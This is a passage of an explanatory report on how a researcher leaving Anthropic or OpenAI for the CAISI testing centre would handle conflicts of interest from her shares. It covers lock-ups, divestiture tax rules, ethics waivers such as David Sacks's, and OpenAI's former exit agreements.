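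Anthropic could afford to do the same for 100 researchers. It would cost about $245 million, less than 1% of the company's $26.8 billion in unrecognised employee stock costs. Losing the researchers would probably hurt the company more, and it would also have to make new grants to their replacements. ExxonMobil did not face this problem with Tillerson because he had already retired.

Setting a share price for the payout would be harder for AI companies than it was for ExxonMobil. Anthropic's share price moved so sharply in the weeks after its listing that the choice of dates for a ten-day average could change the payment substantially. OpenAI, still unlisted in November 2026, would have to use a valuation or a recent private sale, which would give the company more influence over how much a future official received.

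A ban on returning to the industry would also be a bigger sacrifice for a researcher than it was for a retired chief executive. After a year at CAISI, she would still have about $1.47 million in the trust, and she would lose it if she went back to any AI company. Some researchers would refuse those terms, but the ban would give outsiders more reason to trust the findings of those who accepted.

For CAISI, the main drawback is the second year of recusal. A company might avoid it by offering the same terms to staff who leave for universities, charities or private evaluators such as METR. This is less certain to count as equal treatment if staff who leave for a rival company still forfeit everything.

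## Selling the shares: Anthropic's stock market listing

A researcher could end her financial interest in Anthropic by selling her vested shares, but she had no dependable way to sell them until the company listed on 19 November 2026. The listing gave the shares a public price and many buyers. However, staff had agreed to limits on when they could sell, and for most of their shares those limits last until the spring of 2027.

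### Why private shares were hard to sell

Private companies normally restrict transfers of their shares, for instance by requiring company approval for each sale. Anthropic refused to let special purpose vehicles, which pool investors' money to buy a stake, acquire its stock. Anthropic also told the public to assume that any offer of its shares before the listing was invalid, according to the personal finance website Financer. Because of these restrictions, an official ordered to sell Anthropic shares before the listing could not simply look for a buyer.

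Staff instead had to wait for the company to arrange a sale. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026) puts the total of these sales at billions of dollars. In a 2025 buyback, current and former employees with at least two years at the company could sell up to 20% of their shares, for no more than $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Someone with 18,000 shares could have sold 3,600 and would still have had a conflict of interest from the other 14,400. The researcher in the running example, who leaves after 18 months, would not have qualified. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* reported that former OpenAI employees worried about the company's power to decide who could take part in its share sales.

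Without a public market, sellers also had trouble judging whether a price was fair. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026) traces the share price through the company's funding rounds, adjusting for a ten-for-one split in September 2026. In May new investors paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share, more than twice the price in the April tender. On 30 September the board valued a share at about $71.43, which included a discount because holders couldn't easily sell. Nine days later Nasdaq Private Market, which arranges trades in private companies, indicated a price of $85.10. The researcher's 18,000 shares were worth about $1.29 million at the board's valuation and $1.53 million at Nasdaq Private Market's price.

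### Who can sell, and when

According to Financer's account of the final prospectus, the company sold 956.35 million new shares in the offering at $83 each and its seven co-founders sold 23.65 million, so other employees sold none through it. They could sell only on the open market, as their lock-ups (contractual bans on selling) allowed. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that the lock-ups cover about 15.5 billion shares, including shares that holders could still receive from options, RSUs and convertible notes.

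Most holders accepted a lock-up of up to 180 days. The co-founders and certain holders of more than 0.5% of the company accepted one of up to 365 days. Financer counts 18.14 billion shares, including those not yet issued, so 0.5% is about 91 million shares and an ordinary researcher is in the 180-day group. According to Financial Express, the co-founders may transfer up to 29% of their locked shares earlier, once Anthropic has published its first-quarter 2027 results or 180 days have passed.

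Mint reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. Life.ru's *Миллионеры Шрёдингера* (2026) ties the 35% to the results for 2026. Both reports probably refer to the same announcement, because Anthropic included its third-quarter figures in its filings before the listing. Under the prospectus, employees can sell the 35% from the second full trading day after that announcement, which Mint expects early in 2027. The 180-day group can sell its remaining shares after the first-quarter results or from 17 May 2027, whichever comes first.

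Anthropic also releases shares on four fixed dates between 15 December and 2 February. Gulf News (2026) reports that investors with stakes below 0.5% can start selling on the first of these dates. The researcher's stake would be that small, but Mint reports only two early opportunities for employees to sell, so these releases are probably for outside investors. Her lock-up agreement would show whether they apply to her.

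After the two early opportunities, most employees may sell only through a 10b5-1 plan, named after a Securities and Exchange Commission rule on insider trading. The employee sets the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, while she has no inside information. Because she can't change the order after learning something new, the plan gives her a defence against an accusation of insider trading.

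Employees can set up these plans only during a five-day window around each quarterly report, according to Mint, which cites Business Insider. The Commission requires at least 30 days between adopting a plan and the first sale, and Anthropic requires 60 for many employees. If a researcher adopted her plan on 20 May 2027, a 60-day wait would delay her first sale until 19 July, two months after the lock-up ended.

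### Leaving Anthropic for CAISI in December 2026

Resigning doesn't release the researcher from the lock-up. The first-day release included former employees and consultants as well as current ones, which would have been unnecessary if people who left were free to sell. The trading plans, however, are a company policy for employees, according to Mint, and such policies usually stop applying to people who leave, at least once they no longer know anything important that the company hasn't published. Insider trading law still applies to her, so if she left knowing Anthropic's unpublished results, she would have to wait until they were public to sell.

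Suppose she resigns at the end of November 2026 with 18,000 vested shares and starts at CAISI on 14 December. The centre immediately tells her to sell. The table assumes that former employees get the same 35% release as current ones, that both percentages apply to her 18,000 shares, and that Anthropic publishes its annual results before mid-March.

| Date | Event | Shares released so far | Shares still locked |
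|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | First day of trading | 1,800 | 16,200 |
| 14 December 2026 | She joins CAISI and receives the order to sell | 1,800 | 16,200 |
| Early 2027 | Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 8,100 | 9,900 |
| 14 March 2027 | Usual deadline for obeying the order | 8,100 | 9,900 |
| 17 May 2027, after trading closes | Latest end of the 180-day lock-up | 18,000 | 0 |

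The deadline comes from 5 C.F.R. § 2635.403, which gives employees a reasonable time to sell, normally no more than 90 days. The agency may allow longer in cases of unusual hardship, and a contract that forbids the sale seems a good reason to allow it. But an extension doesn't suspend § 208. In April 2027 she would still own 9,900 Anthropic shares, worth $821,700 at the listing price, and would need a waiver to work on matters that could affect their value.

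An early release from the lock-up would therefore help, but neither Financer nor Financial Express mentions one for officials ordered to sell. Lock-up agreements commonly let the lead underwriters, here Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, release a shareholder early at their discretion. Many also allow transfers that a court or regulator orders. An ethics office's instruction to sell might not count as such an order, because the researcher could resign from the government instead of selling.

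She could still ask the banks to release her shares from the lock-up early. Her 18,000 shares are about 0.0001% of those under lock-up, so selling them would not affect the market. The banks might worry more that other holders would ask for the same treatment. If Anthropic also had to consent, she would be asking the company for help just as she joined the body that tests its models. Writing a standard exemption for public officials into the lock-up agreement in advance would avoid this.

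The delay matters less for testing Claude than for other work, because the one-year rule would normally bar her from that testing until the end of November 2027. The shares would mainly stop her from helping to write standards for all frontier companies. If the agency authorised her to work on Claude despite the one-year rule, the lock-up would become the main obstacle to that work too.

### Postponing the tax on a sale

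An official who has to sell shares that have risen in value would normally owe capital gains tax sooner than she had planned, but a certificate of divestiture under 26 U.S.C. § 1043 lets her postpone it. Executive branch officers and employees can apply, as can their spouses and their minor or dependent children if the law attributes those relatives' shares to the official. Staff of private evaluators such as METR can't apply, and neither can special government employees, who include many of the short-term experts the government might want in a crisis.

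The researcher would apply through CAISI's ethics office to the Office of Government Ethics for a certificate of divestiture. The Office must find that the sale is reasonably necessary to comply with conflict-of-interest rules. She needs the certificate before she sells, because the law postpones tax only on property sold under one. It would not cover the 1,800 shares if she sold them on the first day of trading, when she still worked at Anthropic. The certificate also does not override the lock-up, so she would do best to obtain it early and sell each batch of shares as it becomes available.

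Within 60 days of each sale, she must put the proceeds into US government debt or diversified investment funds. A house or shares in another company don't qualify. If she reinvests only part of the money, she owes tax on the gain up to the amount she keeps.

The certificate doesn't postpone tax on the income she receives when RSUs vest. That income is pay for her work, so it is taxed like salary, based on the shares' value when she receives them, even if she sells none. For many Anthropic employees, this tax will be larger than the tax the certificate postpones, because most of the company's RSUs could not turn into shares before the listing.

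Suppose her 18,000 RSUs became shares at $83, and she sold them all under a certificate in May 2027 at $122.18, the record price set on 3 December 2026. The calculation uses the top federal income tax rate of 37%. It leaves out state taxes, payroll taxes, the surtax on investment income, and the shares companies usually withhold to pay tax on vesting.

- Income when the RSUs vest: 18,000 × $83 = $1,494,000. Tax: $552,780, which she can't postpone.
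- Gain on the sale: 18,000 × ($122.18 − $83) = $705,240. Tax: $260,939, which the certificate lets her postpone.

To postpone all of the second bill, she must reinvest the full $2,199,240. If she kept $150,000 to pay other taxes, she would owe $55,500 now and could postpone the rest.

The certificate only postpones the tax. The law treats her new fund as having cost $1,494,000, so the $705,240 gain becomes taxable when she sells the fund. She might pay a lower rate by then. Without the certificate, she would owe 37% because she had held the Anthropic shares for only six months. If she kept the fund long enough to qualify for the 20% top rate on long-term gains, the tax on the original gain would be $141,048, a saving of about $120,000.

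This benefit depends on the share price. On 24 November, less than a week after the listing, the price fell as low as $80.01, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a German market report. At that price she would have had no gain to postpone. A certificate is worth much more to an early employee who exercised options years ago and whose shares have since risen a lot.

### Small holdings and index funds

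An official doesn't have to sell every share. Under 5 C.F.R. § 2640.202, small holdings in listed companies don't count as a disqualifying interest. The long-standing limits depend on the work:

| Type of matter | Limit | Anthropic shares at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| A matter in which the company is a party, such as a test of Claude | $15,000 in all the parties together | 180 |
| A matter between other parties that affects the company, such as a test of a rival's model | $25,000 in all the affected companies that are not parties | 301 |
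| A general matter, such as a standard for frontier developers | $25,000 in any one affected company and $50,000 in all of them | 301 |

The official must also count shares owned by her spouse and minor children. These exemptions did not cover Anthropic shares while the company was private, so even ten shares could have been a problem. After the listing, the researcher could keep 180 shares and work on a test of Claude without breaching § 208, although the one-year rule would still apply.

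Keeping exactly 180 shares would be unwise, because the limits depend on the current market value. Those shares were worth $14,940 at the listing price but $21,992 at the record price in December. She would have lost the exemption without buying any more shares, and would have had to sell some or stop work on the test.

A diversified index fund is much simpler. 5 C.F.R. § 2640.201 exempts an official's interest in the companies a diversified mutual fund owns, however much she has invested. If she put $1,494,000 into a broad fund with 1% of its money in Anthropic, her indirect stake would be $14,940. A 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would then cost her about $1,500, compared with $149,400 if she owned the shares directly. She also has no say in which companies the fund buys.

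If a fund concentrates on one industry, the exemption for its holdings in that industry stops at $50,000. She would therefore still have a disqualifying interest in many of CAISI's matters if she put the money into an AI fund. Such a fund also doesn't count as diversified for a certificate of divestiture.

### Giving the shares to charity

Giving the shares away also counts as divestiture, provided the gift is final and she isn't an officer, director, trustee or employee of the charity. She could use a donor-advised fund, a charitable account whose sponsor takes ownership of the shares and lets the donor recommend grants. Recommending grants would not normally leave her with a financial interest in Anthropic.

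Donating the shares would be unusually attractive at Anthropic because the company matches employees' gifts with its own shares. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, summarising TechCrunch, reports a match of three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. According to Protos, the one-to-one match applies to staff whose offer letters came on or after 17 May 2024, which would include the researcher. If she gave all 18,000 shares and qualified for the match, charities would receive 36,000, worth nearly $3 million at the listing price.

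TechCrunch estimated that employees may already have pledged about $23 billion. Someone who already intended to give her shares away gives up little by divesting, except control over the timing. Anyone else would lose much more by donating shares than by selling them, because a seller keeps the proceeds after tax.

The lock-up also restricts gifts. Báo Quảng Ninh's *Đợt IPO kỷ lục của Anthropic làm dấy lên kỳ vọng* reports that many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. This creates a tax problem for someone who joins the government in December 2026, because her RSU income falls in 2026 but the deduction for most of her gift falls in 2027, when she has only a government salary.

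Suppose she donates 16,200 shares in May 2027. Because she has held them for less than a year, she can deduct at most the $83 a share at which they were originally taxed, or $1,344,600 in total. She can normally deduct such a gift from no more than half her income each year, and carry the rest forward for five years. On a salary of $200,000, she could use only about $600,000 of the deduction before the rest expired. She would also have paid tax when the shares vested, and donating them, unlike selling them, would give her no money to cover it.

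The company match could also raise an ethics question. Under the federal gift rules, an outside company's donation to a charity that an official chose can count as an indirect gift to her. An exception for benefits from previous employment may cover a match under an established company plan, but she would need to ask before accepting it. Completing her donation before resigning from Anthropic would avoid the question, and might be necessary anyway if only employees qualify for the match. However, the lock-up prevents her from doing this with most of her shares.

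### OpenAI is still private

A researcher from OpenAI has fewer ways to sell shares, because the company had not listed by 1 December 2026. It filed confidentially for a listing in June but said that listing "may be a while", according to Bloomberg's *ChatGPT owner OpenAI may delay IPO until 2027 on tech stock volatility* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company now expects to list in the first half of 2027. OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so nobody outside the process knows what lock-up its staff would face or whether officials could sell early.

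If OpenAI listed on 30 June 2027 with a 180-day lock-up and no early releases, its former employees could not sell on the exchange until late December. Someone who joined CAISI a year earlier could still hold her shares throughout her first year, unless OpenAI arranged a private sale and let her take part. Before the listing, she couldn't rely on the small-holding exemptions. Because § 1043 covers private shares, she could apply for a certificate of divestiture, but it would be useful only once she had a buyer.

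## David Sacks: making AI policy under a waiver

An official who can't or won't sell her shares can still work on matters that affect them if she gets a waiver. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency under two waivers from January 2025 to March 2026. He sold stakes in several leading AI companies but kept hundreds of other technology investments while helping to write national AI policy.

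Sacks never tested a model, and he was far richer than any researcher in the earlier examples. But the White House relied on the same statutory test that the Commerce Department would have to apply to a researcher who joined CAISI with Anthropic shares.

### What he sold and what he kept

Sacks co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures in 2017 and remained a partner while he worked for the White House. On 13 June 2025 the White House posted a memorandum about his AI interests. Axios (2025) reported that he was selling his holdings in the companies that build the underlying models and in "hyperscalers", which run the largest data centres, and named xAI and Meta as examples. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), an NPR report, adds Amazon to the companies whose holdings he sold.

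He had therefore owned part of at least one frontier AI company, xAI, which develops the Grok models. Meta also trains large models, and Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. He doesn't appear to have kept a direct stake in a frontier developer, but an indirect one is harder to rule out. Loizos (2025), in *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service*, reported that he had started to sell his interests in about 90 venture capital funds, including funds run by Sequoia, an early backer of OpenAI. Those sales may not have been completed, since fund interests can take a long time to sell.

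Most of Sacks's remaining holdings seem to have been in companies that use AI or sell products based on it. A New York Times investigation in late 2025 counted 708 technology investments in his financial disclosures and judged that 449 were in AI companies his policies could help, according to TechCrunch's *New report examines how David Sacks might profit from Trump administration role*. Craft's investments include Anduril, a defence contractor, and Replit, which makes an AI coding tool, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). Craft had also invested in Vultron, whose AI tools help companies win federal contracts. A source close to Vultron told Loizos that Craft invested before Sacks's appointment.

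The count of 449 is a poor measure of how much money was at stake. Hundreds of small holdings in start-ups could be worth less than one large holding in xAI, and nearly every software company now has some connection to AI. The Times also found that Sacks's filings did not give the value of his remaining AI and crypto investments or the dates when he sold the others. The dates matter because, if he sold his xAI shares in June, he owned them during his first months of advising on AI.

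### The White House's reasons

The reasoning behind the earlier waiver, on cryptocurrency, is easier to follow because Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted it at length in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published. White House counsel David Warrington signed that waiver on 5 March 2025. By then, Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million in digital assets, at least $85 million of which was his own, but he still had stakes in private digital asset companies through Craft. Warrington accepted that Sacks's work could affect the value of those stakes, but concluded that, at under 3.8% of his total investment assets, they were too small to affect his integrity.

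The waiver covered "particular matters of general applicability", according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. These matters affect a whole class of companies, such as a rule for all crypto exchanges. That wording would not cover a contract or an investigation involving one named company, so Sacks would have needed separate permission to work on one that affected his investments.

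Fortune (2025) estimated his net worth at $2 billion. If his investment assets were worth about that much, 3.8% would be $76 million. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told Loizos that such a percentage might be reassuring for a law professor but represented "a heck of a lot of money" for Sacks. She also objected that Warrington had ignored how much the stakes might grow. If the stakes rose tenfold in value while his other assets stayed the same, they would go from 3.8% of the total to about 28%. Her second objection seems stronger, because venture capitalists invest in the hope of gains like that.

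(Loizos describes the 3.8% as Sacks's share of Craft's whole portfolio. Warren's letter, which cites the memorandum page by page, applies it only to the digital-asset companies.)

Clark later called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon issued in advance. The comparison is partly right, since a valid waiver protects an official from prosecution under § 208. But Congress provided for waivers, and the dispute is over whether Warrington had good enough grounds to grant these.

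### Sacks's replies

Sacks answered on his podcast, *All-In*, that he had sold promising investments worth hundreds of millions of dollars and that the job had cost him a lot of money. He also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts of interest among his firm's investments. He hired a defamation law firm to write to the Times, which stood by its reporting.

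The sales count in his favour, particularly the sale of his xAI stake, which later rose sharply in value. But they don't show how much he kept. His statement about the Office is also hard to reconcile with the law, because an official needs a waiver only for an interest that would otherwise disqualify him. Perhaps the Office found that he still had such interests but agreed they were too small to matter.

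Fortune made a more general case for the arrangement, asking whether Washington could have "competence without conflict". It recalled the 2018 hearing at which an elderly senator asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook made money. An experienced investor does know the industry better than most politicians, but this comparison leaves out the options of hiring someone with similar knowledge and fewer investments, or asking Sacks to sell more.

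Some critics objected more to Sacks's policies than to his investments. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order, which Sacks had helped shape, that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. OpenAI and Google had lobbied for such a measure. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, told NPR that his "bigger problem" was Sacks's judgment, an objection Sacks could not have met by selling all his investments.

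### The two tests in § 208(b)

Subsection (b) sets out the exceptions to § 208. Warrington applied the test in § 208(b)(1). The official must first disclose the interest in full, and the person responsible for the appointment must find that the interest is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the integrity of the official's services.

Under the regulations, an agency can consider the type of interest, its dollar value, its size relative to the official's other assets, and how much discretion the official would have. It can consider the predicted gain or loss as well as the shares' current value, which supports Clark's objection. The agency may also weigh the sensitivity of the work, the need for this particular person, and any change in duties that would reduce the risk.

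Section 208(b)(3) sets a different test, available only to special government employees on federal advisory committees. The appointing official reviews the member's financial disclosure and certifies that the need for her services outweighs the potential conflict. She can therefore hold a large stake if the need for her services is great enough. Congress could be more lenient here because a committee only gives advice, and other members can challenge what she says.

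A researcher employed by CAISI to test models could not use the advisory committee test. Her expertise would count in her favour under § 208(b)(1), but the Commerce Department would still have to find that her stake was not substantial.

In both cases the agency that wants to employ the official also decides whether to grant the waiver. It must consult the Office of Government Ethics where practicable and send it a copy of the waiver, but the Office has no veto. Warrington noted that the Office had been consulted and that the decision was within the White House's discretion. Trump had dismissed the Office's Senate-confirmed director a month earlier, so the consultation offered less independent scrutiny than usual.

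An agency must release a waiver to anyone who asks, although it can withhold some details. The financial disclosure behind the waiver may stay confidential. Warren complained that Sacks's form was not public in May 2025, so readers could see the 3.8% figure but could not check it.

### The 130-day limit

Sacks was a special government employee, so he could work for the government no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. The category lets people advise the government part-time while keeping their other jobs. Because § 209 doesn't apply to them, a company can pay them for the time they spend on government work.

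Other ethics rules still bind them:

- § 208 applies in full, so they need a waiver, an exemption or recusal like anyone else.
- The one-year rule on former employers applies, as do the rules on gifts and misuse of office.
- They may not represent a company before the government in a case, contract or similar matter that they have worked on as officials. After 60 days of service in a year, this extends to such matters pending in their own agency.
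- After they leave, they are permanently barred from representing others before the government in specific-party matters on which they worked personally and substantially.

Sacks had said he wanted to spend half his time in Washington and half in Silicon Valley. A year has about 260 weekdays, so this would bring him almost exactly to the 130-day limit. In a letter released by Senator Warren's office (2025) that September, eight members of Congress calculated that he would have passed 130 days on 25 July if he had worked every business day since the inauguration. They asked him for a list of the days he had worked. Craft and the White House said he was within the limit, but there was no public record to confirm this.

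The days are hard to count because any day on which an official does more than trivial work counts as a full day, whether that work is an hour-long policy call from California or ten hours at the White House. A researcher brought in to help with an AI emergency would probably work every day, including weekends, and reach the limit in a little over four months.

On 26 March 2026 Sacks announced that he had used up his time as a special government employee. He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down, moves to advisory role*. The council is a federal advisory committee, so members who are special government employees can seek a waiver under the more lenient test. They would not need a waiver to advise on broad economic policy.

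He remained influential after leaving the job. In June Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described him as stepping back from day-to-day involvement, but in September CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still called him a top Trump adviser on AI. In that interview he said fears about AI were "becoming a panic".

### A reserve corps for AI emergencies

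In a November 2025 report, the Institute for Law & AI proposes using the same employment category for a national AI reserve corps, a group of technical experts whom the government would vet in advance and call up in a crisis. Members would train together regularly and become special government employees for short periods, with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. The Institute suggests four possible homes for the corps, including NIST, which also houses CAISI.

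Existing ways of borrowing experts don't suit frontier researchers well. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies share the cost of a temporary recruit with her employer, but not if the employer is a for-profit company. Agencies can hire consultants from the private sector, but not to do work that regular staff already do. Schedule A allows a wider range of work but doesn't let agencies share the cost, so a researcher might have to take a large pay cut.

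Selling shares makes little sense for someone who is called up for six weeks and couldn't get a certificate of divestiture. The Institute also warns that restrictions after such short service could interfere with her later work.

A standing corps would give ethics officials time to prepare. They could record each member's shares when she joined, update the list every few months, and draft waivers for likely emergencies. The Institute describes seven, including a hostile group using a frontier model to speed up cyberattacks. The officials could not sign a general waiver years in advance, because a waiver has to describe the matter and the interest in enough detail for someone to judge them. But completing a prepared draft might take hours instead of weeks.

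Reservists would usually still work for their companies, so their companies' interests would count as their own. If a Claude model caused the emergency, Anthropic's reservists would know the most about it and have the most serious conflict. A waiver would have to cover the company's interests as well as their shares. The government could call up researchers from other developers instead, but some of them would gain if Anthropic suffered.

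### Detachment 201 and information barriers

In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a unit called Detachment 201. They were Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising Thinking Machines; Andrew Bosworth of Meta; and Shyam Sankar of Palantir. They were reportedly expected to serve about 120 hours a year and did not have to leave their companies.

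The Army reportedly planned to keep them off projects that could benefit them or their companies and to stop them from sharing what they learned with their employers. The second measure is an information barrier, which prevents confidential information from passing between two organisations or teams. It might involve separate computers, restricted files and a written promise not to discuss certain subjects.

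An information barrier protects the Army's secrets and those of rival suppliers, but it doesn't remove a financial interest. If Weil had helped to choose the Army's AI supplier, his OpenAI equity would have given him a reason to favour the company even if he never told a colleague anything. Only recusal, divestiture or a waiver deals with that conflict. The barrier is also hard to enforce, because an executive still knows what he has learned when he returns to his office.

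The Army is large enough to give such officers useful work that doesn't involve their own companies, such as helping to recruit engineers. Officers in a similar unit at CAISI would face the same difficulty as Tech Force managers working there on leave from their companies.

CAISI could hide from a tester which company built a model by removing the names from the answers she grades. That would make it harder for her to favour Anthropic, though someone who had spent 18 months training Claude might recognise its style. Blind grading also works for only part of the job, because a tester who investigates a model's weaknesses usually has to know which model it is.

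### When a tester could reasonably receive a waiver

Suppose the researcher from the earlier examples joins CAISI with 18,000 Anthropic shares and $306,000 in other assets, for a total of $1.8 million at the listing price of $83. The table shows her position if she keeps all the shares, just enough to match Sacks's 3.8%, or only 180. It ignores tax and assumes she invests any sale proceeds in a diversified fund.

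| Anthropic shares kept | Value | Share of her assets | Loss if the price falls 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 | $1,494,000 | 83% | $149,400 |
| 824 | $68,392 | 3.8% | $6,839 |
| 180 | $14,940 | 0.8% | $1,494 |

If she held 180 shares, she would be under the long-standing $15,000 limit and would not need a waiver. If she held 824, a damaging test result might cost her about two weeks' pay at $200,000 a year. A waiver seems defensible in that case, especially if a colleague without shares checked her work. If she held all 18,000, the same result would cost her about nine months' pay, and it would be very hard to call her interest insubstantial.

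Sacks's $76 million stake would pass a test based only on share of assets, and her $1,494,000 stake would fail it, although his was about 50 times larger. This makes some sense, since a loss that would change her life might barely affect him. But such a test lets the richest officials keep the largest stakes, and people who read their findings will notice the dollar amounts. An agency should therefore want both the percentage and the dollar amount to be small.

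Sacks worked on policies for whole industries, where his effect on any one investment was usually diluted and uncertain. But a test of Claude concerns one company, and the result could move its share price within hours. A waiver worded like his crypto waiver wouldn't cover such a test, and a similar percentage would deserve less confidence. The agency could reduce the risk by setting the pass mark in advance, having someone else repeat the test, and letting an official with no shares decide whether to publish the result.

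A temporary waiver would be risky, though the lock-up on Anthropic shares makes it tempting, because the 9,900 shares she would still have in April 2027 are nearly half her assets. Knowing she could sell in May would give her a reason to delay bad news for a few weeks. It would be safer for her to stay out of Anthropic matters until the sale and work on something else.

An emergency strengthens the case for a waiver but doesn't reduce her stake. If CAISI urgently needed to know how Claude was trained, it could instead ask Anthropic to send engineers to answer questions. The engineers would not be officials, so § 208 would not apply to them, and government staff could treat their answers as coming from the company.

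## OpenAI's exit agreements: vested shares under company control

An official can end a conflict of interest by selling her vested shares only if the company lets her keep and sell them. Until mid-2024, OpenAI's contracts allowed it to cancel the vested equity of people who left without promising never to criticise it, and to decide which former employees could sell. OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's vested equity, and it has since withdrawn these terms. While they lasted, a former employee who evaluated OpenAI's models had to worry about whether the company would let her keep and sell her shares, as well as about their price.

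### What departing staff had to sign

OpenAI's staff held profit participation units at the time. To keep their vested units, people who left had to sign a "general release" within 60 days. That phrase usually means a waiver of legal claims, so new employees who noticed the requirement in their joining papers had little reason to worry. But the document OpenAI gave departing employees also contained a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed this on 17 May 2024 in a report that Willison (2024) quotes, and wrote that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it.

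Five days later, Vox published Piper's account of the underlying documents. In two cases the exit papers expired after seven days, and the company resisted requests for more time to consult a lawyer. When one employee still declined to sign, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead told him he could not take part in future share sales, which would have left him with no practical way to sell them.

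Documents for the holding company that managed staff equity also allowed OpenAI to reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero and to choose who took part in share sales. OpenAI could also buy back a former employee's units at any time for their "fair market value". Former employees told CNBC that they had declared a fair market value of $0 to the tax authorities whenever they received units, and they feared that OpenAI could use the same figure to take the units for nothing. OpenAI said it had never required a repurchase at $0.

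### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. He wrote online that he wanted to be able to criticise the company, although he wasn't yet sure what he would say. He was still not free to reveal internal information, because he had accepted confidentiality terms when he joined.

Kokotajlo found the equity hard to value but thought it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. When another commenter asked what he meant, he confirmed that the family had $15 left for every $85 he was giving up.

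Kokotajlo expected to lose equity he had already earned, unlike Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic before any shares vested. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

According to the 2024 online article *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a few others had also left without signing the agreement, or had never received it. But Kokotajlo described his choice publicly, and Piper's reporting followed.

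### Altman's apology and the release

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 18 May. He said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so over an unsigned agreement. He also said he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then found his signature on the holding company's April 2023 documents, which contained the cancellation clauses. The signature doesn't prove he read every clause, but it makes his denial harder to believe. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it only about a month earlier.

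On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. Kokotajlo therefore kept the equity he had expected to lose. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company also released most former staff from their promises not to disparage it. The release excluded agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Piper later wrote that this exception covered OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever and probably the OpenAI leaders who had left to found Anthropic.

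One recipient of OpenAI's release pointed out that the original agreement required both parties to sign any change, but the company had only sent an email. A court would probably still hold OpenAI to its word if someone had relied on the email and spoken out. Another former employee, who had worked there in 2017, noticed that he was free to criticise OpenAI but not to reveal that he had ever promised not to. He asked for permission before mentioning it.

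### Who could sell, and how much

Kokotajlo could not turn his units into cash until OpenAI let former staff sell. By June 2024 the company had held three tender offers, the first in mid-2021. Former employees typically sold months after current ones. In at least two of the offers, former employees could sell at most $2 million each, while current employees could sell up to $10 million.

Those limits would have been a serious obstacle for someone who moved to a government testing institute with $10 million in vested units. If the price stayed the same and OpenAI held one sale a year, she would have needed five sales to sell them all, and would have had a conflict of interest for about four years after the first. A colleague who stayed at OpenAI could have sold the same amount in one sale, despite having no need to sell.

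Former employees at rival companies had to arrange separate deals with OpenAI or investors it had approved. OpenAI explained that the law required it to give certain information to everyone in the same tender offer, and that this had included detailed financial data and unannounced dealings with Microsoft. The explanation is reasonable for competitors. Letting a government tester take part would also be a problem, because she might receive confidential financial information about a company whose models she was testing.

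OpenAI's control over its equity delayed one evaluator's divestiture. In a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a former OpenAI employee at METR (apparently Beth Barnes, its head of research) wrote that she had sold all her OpenAI equity in 2023 to reduce any real or perceived conflict of interest. She would have sold earlier, but could sell only intermittently. OpenAI had not let her donate the units or give them to a colleague, so in September 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of the proceeds.

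### Publishing a damaging finding

Suppose an evaluator holds $1,494,000 of vested OpenAI units under the terms in force before May 2024, and has to report that a new model's safeguards are easy to bypass. If the finding cuts the value of OpenAI's equity by 10%, she loses $149,400, and every other holder loses the same proportion. If the company cancels her units, she loses their entire value and other holders lose nothing. A one-in-ten chance of cancellation would cost her as much on average as a guaranteed 10% fall in price.

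The company's control over share sales could also influence findings that would not affect the share price. A report with little commercial importance might still embarrass the company and annoy the executives who decide who can join the next sale. OpenAI's exit papers limited sales to people who complied with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI". After publishing, the evaluator would have to wait months to learn whether she still qualified, and would have a reason to stay on good terms with the company in the meantime.

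OpenAI would have had good reason not to punish her. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had received one of these agreements, argued that enforcing one would have looked extremely bad, so the agreements' effect depended mainly on how constrained people felt. The METR commenter said that fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions. She thought confidentiality agreements and the companies' informal power did more to discourage criticism. For example, a company could become less willing to collaborate on research, or could make life harder for a critic's colleagues.

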